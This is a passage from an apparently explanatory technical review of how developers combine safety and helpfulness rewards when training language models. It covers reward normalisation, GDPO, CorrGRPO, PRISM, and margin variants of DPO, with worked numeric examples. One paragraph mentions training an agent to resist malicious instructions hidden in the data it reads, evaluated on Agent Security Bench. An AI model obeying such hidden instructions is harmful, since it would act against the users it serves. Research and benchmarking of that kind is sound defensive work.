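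A second version makes a small random change to the policy and has people compare interactions from before and after the change. This needs fewer comparisons per step, but the first term shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps instead of 4 times.

The proofs make several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the policy has separate parameters for each combination.
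- The algorithm knows the exact formula that links differences in value to people's choices.
- At least one policy exceeds the required level of harmlessness by some fixed amount.
- People provide new judgements at every step.

A language model shares its parameters across all conversations, so the proofs don't cover it. Collecting the human judgements would also be prohibitively expensive. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithms only on a simulated problem with ten states and four actions, using simulated judges. Even at that size, 64 judges comparing one pair of interactions for each of the 40 state-action combinations would make 5,120 judgements per step, counting helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The first version gained little from having more than 64 judges, while the second converged much more slowly and did markedly worse with only 16.

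Even without the fitted models, estimating values requires assuming a formula for how people choose. If that formula is wrong, the estimates are wrong too, however many people vote. The requirement also still applies to average harmlessness, so a policy can satisfy it while occasionally causing severe harm.

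## What scaling and normalisation do to a combined reward

In a weighted sum of safety and helpfulness scores, each score's influence depends on both the weight the developer assigns it and how widely it varies. The assigned weight is the nominal weight, and the score's actual influence on which answers earn a high reward is its effective weight. Suppose that among answers to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and safety scores have one of 0.5. With equal nominal weights, helpfulness then has about four times the effective weight of safety.

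In a toy problem from *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026), an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and two conflicting rewards are $1-y^2$ and $1-(1-y)^2$. Their equal-weight sum is highest at $y=0.5$, where each reward is 0.75. If the second reward's scale were doubled, with the same judgements and equal weights, the best answer would move to $y=0.67$. Measured on the original scales, the first reward would fall to 0.56 and the second would rise to 0.89.

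The effect of a weight also depends on the correlation between the scores. For two rewards with a standard deviation of 1, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and correlation $\rho$, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) gives the covariance of the weighted sum with the second reward as $w_2 + w_1\rho$. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, the covariance of the sum with safety is 0.5 if the scores are uncorrelated, but zero if their correlation is −0.5, as it might be on risky prompts. In the second case, answers with a high combined reward are no safer on average than the rest, even though safety has a positive weight.

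### A margin in one reward model

Training one reward model with a margin and the other without can easily shift the balance between helpfulness and safety by accident. The figures below are calculated from a hypothetical case. Suppose 90% of annotators find answer A more helpful than answer B, and 90% find it less safe. With the plain loss, the reward gaps (A minus B) are +2.20 for helpfulness and −2.20 for safety, so an equal sum gives 0 and favours neither answer. If only the helpfulness model is trained with a margin of 3, its gap becomes +5.08 and the sum becomes +2.88. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy for that reward multiplies the odds of A over B by about 18.

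A larger safety weight can't fully repair this, because the margin stretches some gaps more than others:

| Share preferring one answer | Gap, plain loss | Gap, margin 3 | Safety weight needed to restore balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.32 | 5.7 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.70 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.08 | 2.3 |

The last column assumes that annotators are as divided on helpfulness as they are on safety. If a developer picked 2.3 to balance the clear cases, helpfulness would still outweigh safety in the contested ones.

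Using the same margin in both models restores the tie between A and B, but it distorts the combined reward when the two majorities differ in size. If 90% find A more helpful and only 60% find it less safe, the helpfulness gap should be about 5.4 times the safety gap. With a margin of 3 in both models, the helpfulness gap is only 2.2 times the safety gap, so a narrow majority on safety gets more influence than its size justifies.

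Converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each pair of scores is centred on zero, the gaps of 5.08 and 2.20 become 0.85 and 0.50, and the sum still favours A by 0.35.

### What whitening fixes

Llama 2 applied whitening to its combined reward. Whitening keeps rewards in a stable range, so a given learning rate and KL coefficient have roughly the same effect when a new reward model uses a different scale. But it divides every reward in a batch by the same standard deviation, so if the developer has already added two scores together, whitening doesn't change their ratio.

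Four made-up answers show the difference. Their helpfulness scores are 0 or 6, and their safety scores are 0 or 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, then whitened | Each whitened, then summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 6 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Helpful and unsafe | 6 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 0 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Unhelpful and unsafe | 0 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

If the two rewards are summed and then whitened, becoming helpful raises a response's combined reward by 1.97 and becoming safe raises it by 0.33, the same six-to-one ratio as before. Whitening each reward before summing makes both increases equal to 2.

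Llama 2's gate uses either the safety score or the helpfulness score for each answer, so it never adds them. But it whitens safety scores from risky prompts together with helpfulness scores from other prompts. If safety scores vary twice as much as helpfulness scores among answers to the same prompt, they still do after whitening, and PPO makes larger updates on the risky prompts. In a sum, the same difference in spread would give safety more weight than helpfulness in each answer's reward.

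Whitening also preserves the shape of the distribution. If a margin has pushed scores into two clusters, they stay in two clusters, and outliers remain outliers. If 99 answers score 0 and one scores −50, the whitened scores are 0.10 and −9.95. That single answer dominates the batch and would shrink a difference of 1 between two ordinary answers to about 0.2.

### Normalising each reward first

GRPO normalises within the group of answers to one prompt instead of across the batch. Developers with several rewards usually add them first, so the division comes too late to balance them. At Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed reversing the order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes an advantage for each reward $k$ and answer $j$, adds the advantages with weights, and normalises the total across the batch:

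$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)}-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

The motivating example has two binary rewards and two answers per prompt. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group, where the second answer earned one reward, and 0 and 2 in another, where it earned both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, because it divides by each group's own standard deviation (computed with $n-1$). Normalising each reward before adding them gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second (before the batch step), so the answer that earned both rewards gets a stronger push.

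Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) show in *BalCapRL* that continuous rewards have the same problem. For image captions, GRPO treated an accurate but incomplete caption the same as a complete but less accurate one when their total rewards were equal. Whether this is a fault depends on the developer's aim, since a developer who means the weighted sum literally wants equal totals to count equally.

GDPO doesn't resolve a direct conflict between two equally weighted rewards either. If one answer is helpful and unsafe and the other is safe and unhelpful, their normalised rewards cancel and both advantages are zero. The advantages also cancel when three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each reward is one minus the other, although Liu and colleagues suggest that the third answer can prevent this. GDPO strengthens updates when the rewards agree, but the result of a balanced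 tradeoff depends on the weights.

The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. The results, in percent, are averages over five runs:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
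| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Omitting the division also separates the two example groups, but the model trained that way never learned the format. GDPO's gains are harder to interpret because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Normalising each reward separately raises the effective weight of format, so GRPO with rescaled rewards might have achieved some of the same improvement.

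The mathematics experiment used two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a difference in range can't explain the result. The table shows results on AIME, a hard competition test. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over the length limit, in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
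| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, conditional length reward | 55.4 / 85.6 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |

Excluding the last row, the experiment covered three models and five benchmarks. GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, and its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The evidence that GDPO improves length control is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves mathematical accuracy. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a separate ablation with two other rewards, in which accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but peaked early and gradually declined when the raw rewards were added before normalisation.

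### Conditional rewards

With both methods, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps because brevity was the easier reward, and correctness fell during that time. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this on the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. These reductions changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

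Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short answer then earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Early in training, correctness dipped only slightly, and GDPO's final accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. Part of that gain probably came from allowing more long answers, since the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Once the reward was conditional, however, changing its weight had a predictable effect.

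None of these experiments tested safety, and their rewards came from rules and answer checks rather than learned preference models. The lesson about conditional rewards is also hard to transfer, because which reward is easier to get depends on the prompt. Almost any answer to a recipe request is safe, so a developer might make the safety reward conditional on helpfulness. But for a request for bomb-making instructions, that rule would withhold the safety reward from a plain refusal. In that case the helpfulness reward is easier to get, by giving a detailed answer, so it should depend on safety instead.

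### Objections to normalising each reward

Olaleye and colleagues derive effective weights for GDPO by treating the normalising statistics as fixed. On each prompt $x$, GDPO weights reward $k$ by $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of that reward among the answers. A reward that barely varies therefore gets a large weight, although one that doesn't vary at all contributes nothing.

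For binary rewards, the distortion is modest. Suppose four of eight answers are helpful and one is unsafe. After normalisation, the difference between safe and unsafe is 2.83 and the difference between helpful and unhelpful is 1.87, so safety counts about 1.5 times as much. A developer may want rare violations to carry this extra weight.

The distortion can be severe for continuous scores. For example, four harmless answers about a recipe might have safety scores of 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98, perhaps because two include a warning about hot oil. If two of the answers score 0.2 for helpfulness and two score 0.8, the safety difference of 0.01 counts as much as the helpfulness difference of 0.6 after normalisation, so the policy could learn to add warnings to everything. Olaleye and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their tool-calling experiment, where a length reward varied only between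 0.61 and 0.76 among answers that passed the main check.

Using the raw scores would have given the right result for the recipe. Reward models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss share a unit, so a tiny gap in the safety score means people have almost no preference between the answers on safety. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation discards this information. Normalising each reward is easier to justify when the scales are arbitrary or when a margin has already distorted them.

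Normalising each reward across the whole batch is a compromise, since the tiny differences on the recipe prompt would stay small relative to those on risky prompts. In Olaleye and colleagues' two-reward test, this version got slightly less training reward than GDPO (0.965 compared with 0.986, out of a possible 1.5).

Two other groups' comparisons of GRPO and GDPO show smaller and less consistent gains than Nvidia's. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards, and Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling with two, three or four. The figures are accuracy on test problems, from 0 to 100:

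| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Tool calling, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Tool calling, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Coding, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| Coding, 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| Coding, 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 |
| Coding, 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 |

GDPO led clearly in only two of the seven rows. In one row, with three tool-calling rewards, the standard deviation of GRPO's results across runs was 7.6 points, more than the difference between the methods. With four rewards, GDPO reached a much higher training reward than GRPO but was no more accurate on new problems. A higher combined reward in training is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

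*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts to use variants of GDPO and concludes that extra rewards should depend on correctness instead of being treated as equal to it. This agrees with Nvidia's result on conditional rewards. The failures are weaker evidence against the normalisation itself, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

Hu and colleagues propose CorrGRPO, which keeps the sum of rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by, so that a reward with a large scale doesn't determine the size of the update. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO calculates the divisor from the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. This changes how much each prompt counts but not the balance between the rewards.

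CorrGRPO was also tested on a problem similar to balancing safety and helpfulness. An agent earned one reward for completing the user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. On Agent Security Bench, all three models got a higher combined score for the two with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, by 3.3, 16.5 and 1.3 points. The comparison didn't include GDPO.

Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlation between rewards, or "whiten" them, before adding them. This can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the transformed weights are 2.94 and −2.01. In a mathematics experiment with rewards this similar, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the policy earned more by giving correct answers in the wrong format. The sign reverses when the correlation exceeds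 $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two original weights, so it cannot happen with equal weights. A developer with two scorers trained on overlapping data would need to check their correlation before using the method with unequal weights.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid adding rewards in training. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that imitates answers failing on any reward. All of them share a single language model, and a short learned prefix switches it between roles. At each step of writing, the system adds the policies' logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes the probability of each next token:

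$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Suppose the next word will begin either an answer or a refusal. The helpfulness policy favours answering by 2 logits, the safety policy favours refusing by 2, and the negative policy favours answering by 1. With $\alpha = 0.525$ for both positive policies and $\gamma = 0.05$, the mixture favours refusing by 0.05 logits and answers 49% of the time. Raising the safety weight to 0.8 and lowering the helpfulness weight to 0.25 reduces the probability of answering to 24%, without retraining.

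The formula comes from the same KL-penalised objective as DPO. In theory, the mixture is the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards minus a shared penalty for failures, so the method mainly changes how training reaches the tradeoff rather than the tradeoff itself. This result is exact if the mixture combines the probabilities of whole answers, but only approximate if it combines logits one token at a time.

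The mixture still depends on an arbitrary scale, now that of the logits rather than the rewards. If further training made the helpfulness policy favour answering by 4 logits instead of 2, the equal-weight mixture would answer 73% of the time.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on Qwen2.5-3B with a helpfulness reward model and a cost model for harm. They trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset and evaluated on three sets of prompts. Higher is better for both scores:

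| Method | Alpaca: helpful | Harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum | 3.03 | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.03 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GRPO, product | 3.02 | 3.48 | 3.02 | 4.03 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 4.02 | 4.79 | 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 3.14 | 4.15 | 4.86 | 6.36 |

PRISM did best in every column, by 0.02 to 0.16. This is direct evidence on safety and helpfulness, which Nvidia's experiments lack, but it is weak. The comparison has no repeated runs and no scores for the untrained model. The three other methods scored so similarly that their training may have changed the model very little. The scores also appear to come from the same two models that supplied the training rewards, so PRISM may only have been better at exploiting those models.

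The GDPO row may not represent Nvidia's method, because Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO normalises the final advantages within each group instead of across the batch. In the example with two answers per prompt, this gives the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages again.

On tool calling, replacing PRISM's separate positive policies with a shared one lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 52.6%, a small effect given that separate policies are the method's central idea. Liang and colleagues also showed in the same task that raising a policy's weight after training improves the corresponding quality, but they didn't try this with safety and helpfulness. With two rewards, the system runs three versions of the model for every token. Running them in parallel kept the delay almost unchanged, at 2.04 seconds per answer compared with 2.01, but computation still grows with the number of rewards.

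### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Scaling also matters for a single reward. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy tends to write. A less accurate model can train the policy faster if its scores for those answers are further apart.

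The reason is visible with two possible answers. If the policy gives the better one with probability $p$, the gradient that raises its logit is

$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}})$$

Suppose $p=0.5$. A scorer that always orders the answers correctly but separates their scores by only 0.1 gives a push of $0.25\times0.1=0.025$. A scorer that separates them by 2 but gets the order wrong on one prompt in ten gives an average push of $0.25\times2\times(0.9-0.1)=0.40$, which is 16 times as strong.

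Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the result depends on the policy as well as the scorer. The factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, but only about 0.01 when the policy gives one answer 99% of the time. One policy can therefore learn quickly and another slowly from the same reward model. Accuracy on a fixed test set, often with answers from other models, doesn't measure this difference.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would strengthen the training signal, but it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Whitening the scores across the batch may not help, because much of the variation in a batch can be between prompts. If answers to one prompt score around −5 and answers to another around 5, the batch's standard deviation is about 5, so whitening shrinks a gap of 0.1 between two answers to the same prompt to 0.02.

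GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group, which restores small gaps but also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the bound becomes 100 times as high, other things being equal. The division enlarges a small gap just as much when it comes from an error in the reward model as when it reflects a real preference.

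Normalisation cannot recover a difference that is missing from the sampled answers. If a policy gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one. In the other groups, every answer has the same safe/unsafe label, so the label contributes nothing to the advantage, whatever its weight.

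## Margins and second rewards in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate scoring step, so developers have to build a second goal or the strength of a preference into the preference pairs or the loss. Many methods do this with a margin, which can represent how much better the chosen answer is or the difference between the two answers' scores on a second reward.

### The weight already in DPO's gradient

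Let $d$ be the implicit reward gap of a pair. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the gradient of the DPO loss in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-d)$ sets its strength, which is 0.953 when the implicit gap is −3 and 0.047 when it is 3. DPO therefore already weights a pair that the implicit reward orders badly wrong about 20 times as heavily as one it orders clearly right.

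This weight depends on the policy's current error, not on how much people preferred the chosen answer. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, which makes every implicit gap 0 and every weight 0.5. On the first update, a pair whose answers differ only by a spelling mistake therefore gets the same weight as a pair in which one answer explains how to make a bomb.

The implicit reward also measures change from the reference model, not the answer's probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −20, and training moves them to −35 and −25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit gap is $0.1\times(5+5)=1$, and the weight has fallen to 0.269. Yet the rejected answer is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that a DPO model still gave the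 rejected answer a higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs it ordered correctly by implicit reward.

### One margin for every pair

SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, removes the reference model and adds the same margin $\gamma$ to every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x) - \gamma\right)$$

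Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the implicit reward is the average log-probability per token multiplied by $\beta$. Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to the quantity that guides generation. They took the margin from research on classifiers, where a wider separation between classes often improves performance on new data.

Suppose $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, and the average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The gap, multiplied by $\beta$, is 0.4. The push to widen it is 0.40 without a margin and 0.65 with one. The push is still 0.5 when the difference in average log-probability reaches $\gamma/\beta$, here 0.5 per token, and it fades gradually beyond that point, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes it as ending there.

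A SimPO margin is not comparable with a DPO margin of the same size. If two answers are 200 tokens each, a difference of 0.5 in log-probability per token adds up to 100, so the preferred answer is $e^{100}$ times as probable as the rejected one. In DPO with $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 corresponds to a change of only 10 from the reference model in the log-ratio of the two answers.

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's two changes one at a time and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical questions). In both tests, a GPT-4 model compares the answers with a fixed competitor's, and the results are given as win rates in percent. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length because the judge tends to favour long answers.

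| Starting model | Test | DPO | SimPO | SimPO, margin 0 | SimPO, no length averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 16.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 16.3 |

Length averaging had the largest effect in every row. The margin accounted for most of SimPO's lead over DPO when training started from the base model, but it added only 1.2 and 0.5 points when training started from the instruct model. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 31% is about 1.6 points, so these two gains could be due to chance.

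Meng and colleagues also varied the margin. As it grew, the model ordered a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval win rate rose and then fell, so a developer who tuned the margin on pair accuracy alone would set it too high. The average log-probability of the chosen answers also fell as the margin grew, which suggests that the loss widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers partly by making good answers less likely. Meng and colleagues recommend margins between 0.5 and 1.5.

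SimPO uses no information about preference strength, so its gain must come from widening gaps in general, as with the batch-average margins for reward models. It also has no KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close anyway, helped by a small learning rate and varied data, but they acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers got worse. *The Alignment Paradox* makes the related objection that the loss does not depend on whether the chosen answer is true, so a constant margin can make the model more confident in a false answer that annotators liked.

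### An offset that grows with the score difference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep DPO's implicit reward but give each pair its own margin, which they call an offset. The method, ODPO, sets it from scores that people or a classifier gave the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad m = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_c)-\text{score}(y_r)\big)$$

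where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ controls how much the offset counts. With $\alpha=0$ this is plain DPO. Amini and colleagues justify the formula by adding Gumbel-distributed noise to each implicit reward, which makes $\sigma(d-m)$ the probability that the noisy gap exceeds $m$, as for the top grade in the ordered logit model.

In their main experiments $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha = 1$. This choice changes what the offset does, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The pushes below follow from the formula, for a pair with an implicit gap of 0:

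| Score difference | Offset | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.643 |

At a gap of 0, a score difference of $\Delta$ gives a push of $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$, which is nearly proportional to $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is small. The logarithmic offset therefore acts much like a loss weight, barely increasing the push on clear pairs and nearly removing it from near-ties.

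Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score them. Two positive reviews could differ by at most 0.5 on their scale, so such pairs always had a negative offset, while a positive and a negative review differed by 1 to 2. The researchers trained models with many values of $\beta$ and plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting model. They then counted how many of the models that no other model beat on both measures came from each method. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, ODPO produced all of them, and with 7,500 it produced 66%.

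The second experiment is closer to safety. A classifier scored the toxicity of answers from GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO almost halved it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO, whose share of the best tradeoffs fell from 100% to 57%. ODPO also learns from the scores, which DPO discards, and this extra information seems to matter most when pairs are scarce.

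The third experiment used human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries on 100 test prompts at five sampling temperatures, and ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of the comparisons. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors above 50%. The evidence for ODPO is therefore stronger for classifier scores than for human grades like those Meta collected.

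The ablation of $f$ supports reading the offset as a weight. The sentiment model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm, but needed a divergence of about 1 to do so with the raw score difference, which is always positive. Both versions did better than DPO overall. In the ablation of $\alpha$, larger values gave higher rewards but moved the policy further from its starting point.

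### Matching a gap instead of exceeding it

Nvidia took another approach with Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a method from its work on Nemotron-4 340B, a language model released in 2024. RPO trains the implicit gap to match the gap given by a separate reward model. If $g$ is the reward model's gap and $\eta$ converts its scale, a loss that does this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad p=\sigma(\eta g)$$

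This is the soft-label loss with the probability taken from a reward model. It is lowest when $d=\eta g$. A margin, by contrast, sets only a lower limit, and even beyond that limit the push never quite stops. For a margin of 1 and a target of 1, the pushes are:

| Implicit gap | Plain DPO | Margin 1 | Match to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | −0.222 |

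At a gap of 3, matching narrows the gap while the other two losses keep widening it. Narrowing helps when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one, because DPO would keep lowering the probability of a good answer. Matching also relies more on the reward model. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, $g$ is negative and training reverses the annotator's choice, whereas a margin can only weaken the push towards the chosen answer.

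Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also matches a target, but uses the same one for every pair. Its loss is $(h - 1/(2\tau))^2$, where $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, so $\tau=0.1$ gives a target of 5. *Suan* (2026) explains that the target is meant to reduce overfitting by stopping the implicit gap from growing without limit. However, a single wrong label can have a large effect, because the gradient of the squared loss with respect to $h$ grows with the distance from the target. The gradient is five times as large at $h=-20$ as at $h=0$, whereas DPO's levels off.

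In Meng and colleagues' comparison, IPO scored 3.3 to 6.5 points lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. This counts against a constant target, but it is weak evidence about RPO, which gives pairs different targets and whose push towards the target levels off.

### When both answers become more or less likely

All of these losses depend only on a difference between the two answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that this difference can grow in three ways. The chosen answer can become more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. But both can also become less likely, with the rejected answer falling further, or more likely, with the chosen answer rising further. Yuan and colleagues call the cause gradient entanglement. It affects plain DPO too, since they use "margin-based" for any loss built on the difference.

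The reason is that both answers share the model's parameters. Let $G_c$ and $G_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) \approx C\big(\|G_c\|^2 - \langle G_c,G_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\approx C\big(\langle G_c,G_r\rangle - \|G_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-d)$. The inner product $\langle G_c,G_r\rangle$ measures how far a change that makes one answer more likely does the same for the other. Both answers move in the intended direction only if

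$$\langle G_c,G_r\rangle \le \min\big(\|G_c\|^2,\ \|G_r\|^2\big)$$

Three made-up cases with $C=0.01$ show the possible outcomes:

| $\Vert G_c\Vert^2$ | $\Vert G_r\Vert^2$ | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

The gap widens and the loss falls in every row, so a developer who watched only the loss would see nothing wrong.

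The last row is the dangerous one for safety. Suppose the chosen answer is a refusal with a probability of 0.1% and the rejected one is a short harmful answer with a probability of 1%. If 100 steps each had the effect in the last row, the refusal's probability would rise to 5.5% and the harmful answer's to 2.7%. The model would then favour the refusal, but users would see the harmful answer almost three times as often as before. In principle, the risk is greatest for harmful answers that the model is already likely to write, because an answer's gradient tends to be small when the model gives each of the answer's tokens a high probability.

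If both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%. Those other answers may not be in the data. They could be better refusals or other harmful answers, and the loss is the same either way.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on comparisons of summaries. With DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both tended to fall, which fits their observation that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient. The harmful case, in which both rise, is therefore probably less common under DPO than the case in which both fall, though they didn't run this test on safety data.

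The inner product is large mainly when the two answers share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove for a simplified model that if each answer is a single token and the two differ, the inner product is negative, so the chosen answer's probability rises and the rejected answer's falls. If the answers differ in one word and then continue identically, the chosen answer's probability rises at the differing word and falls on the words after it. They checked this with GPT-2 and sentiment labels. The chosen answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", less likely when both ended in the word "sentiment", and less likely still when a longer shared ending followed.

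The check also exposed a weakness in the theory. In the cases with a shared ending, the measured gradients still met the condition, so the chosen answer should have become more likely, but it didn't. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for a single small step may be too loose. The condition is therefore better for explaining the direction of the problem than for predicting when it will occur.

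The result implies that DPO training is risky on safety pairs whose answers differ by only a small edit. A developer might change only the dangerous step in a harmful answer so that the pair isolates the safety difference. The two answers would then share nearly all their tokens, and DPO could lower the probability of both.

### Remedies for entanglement

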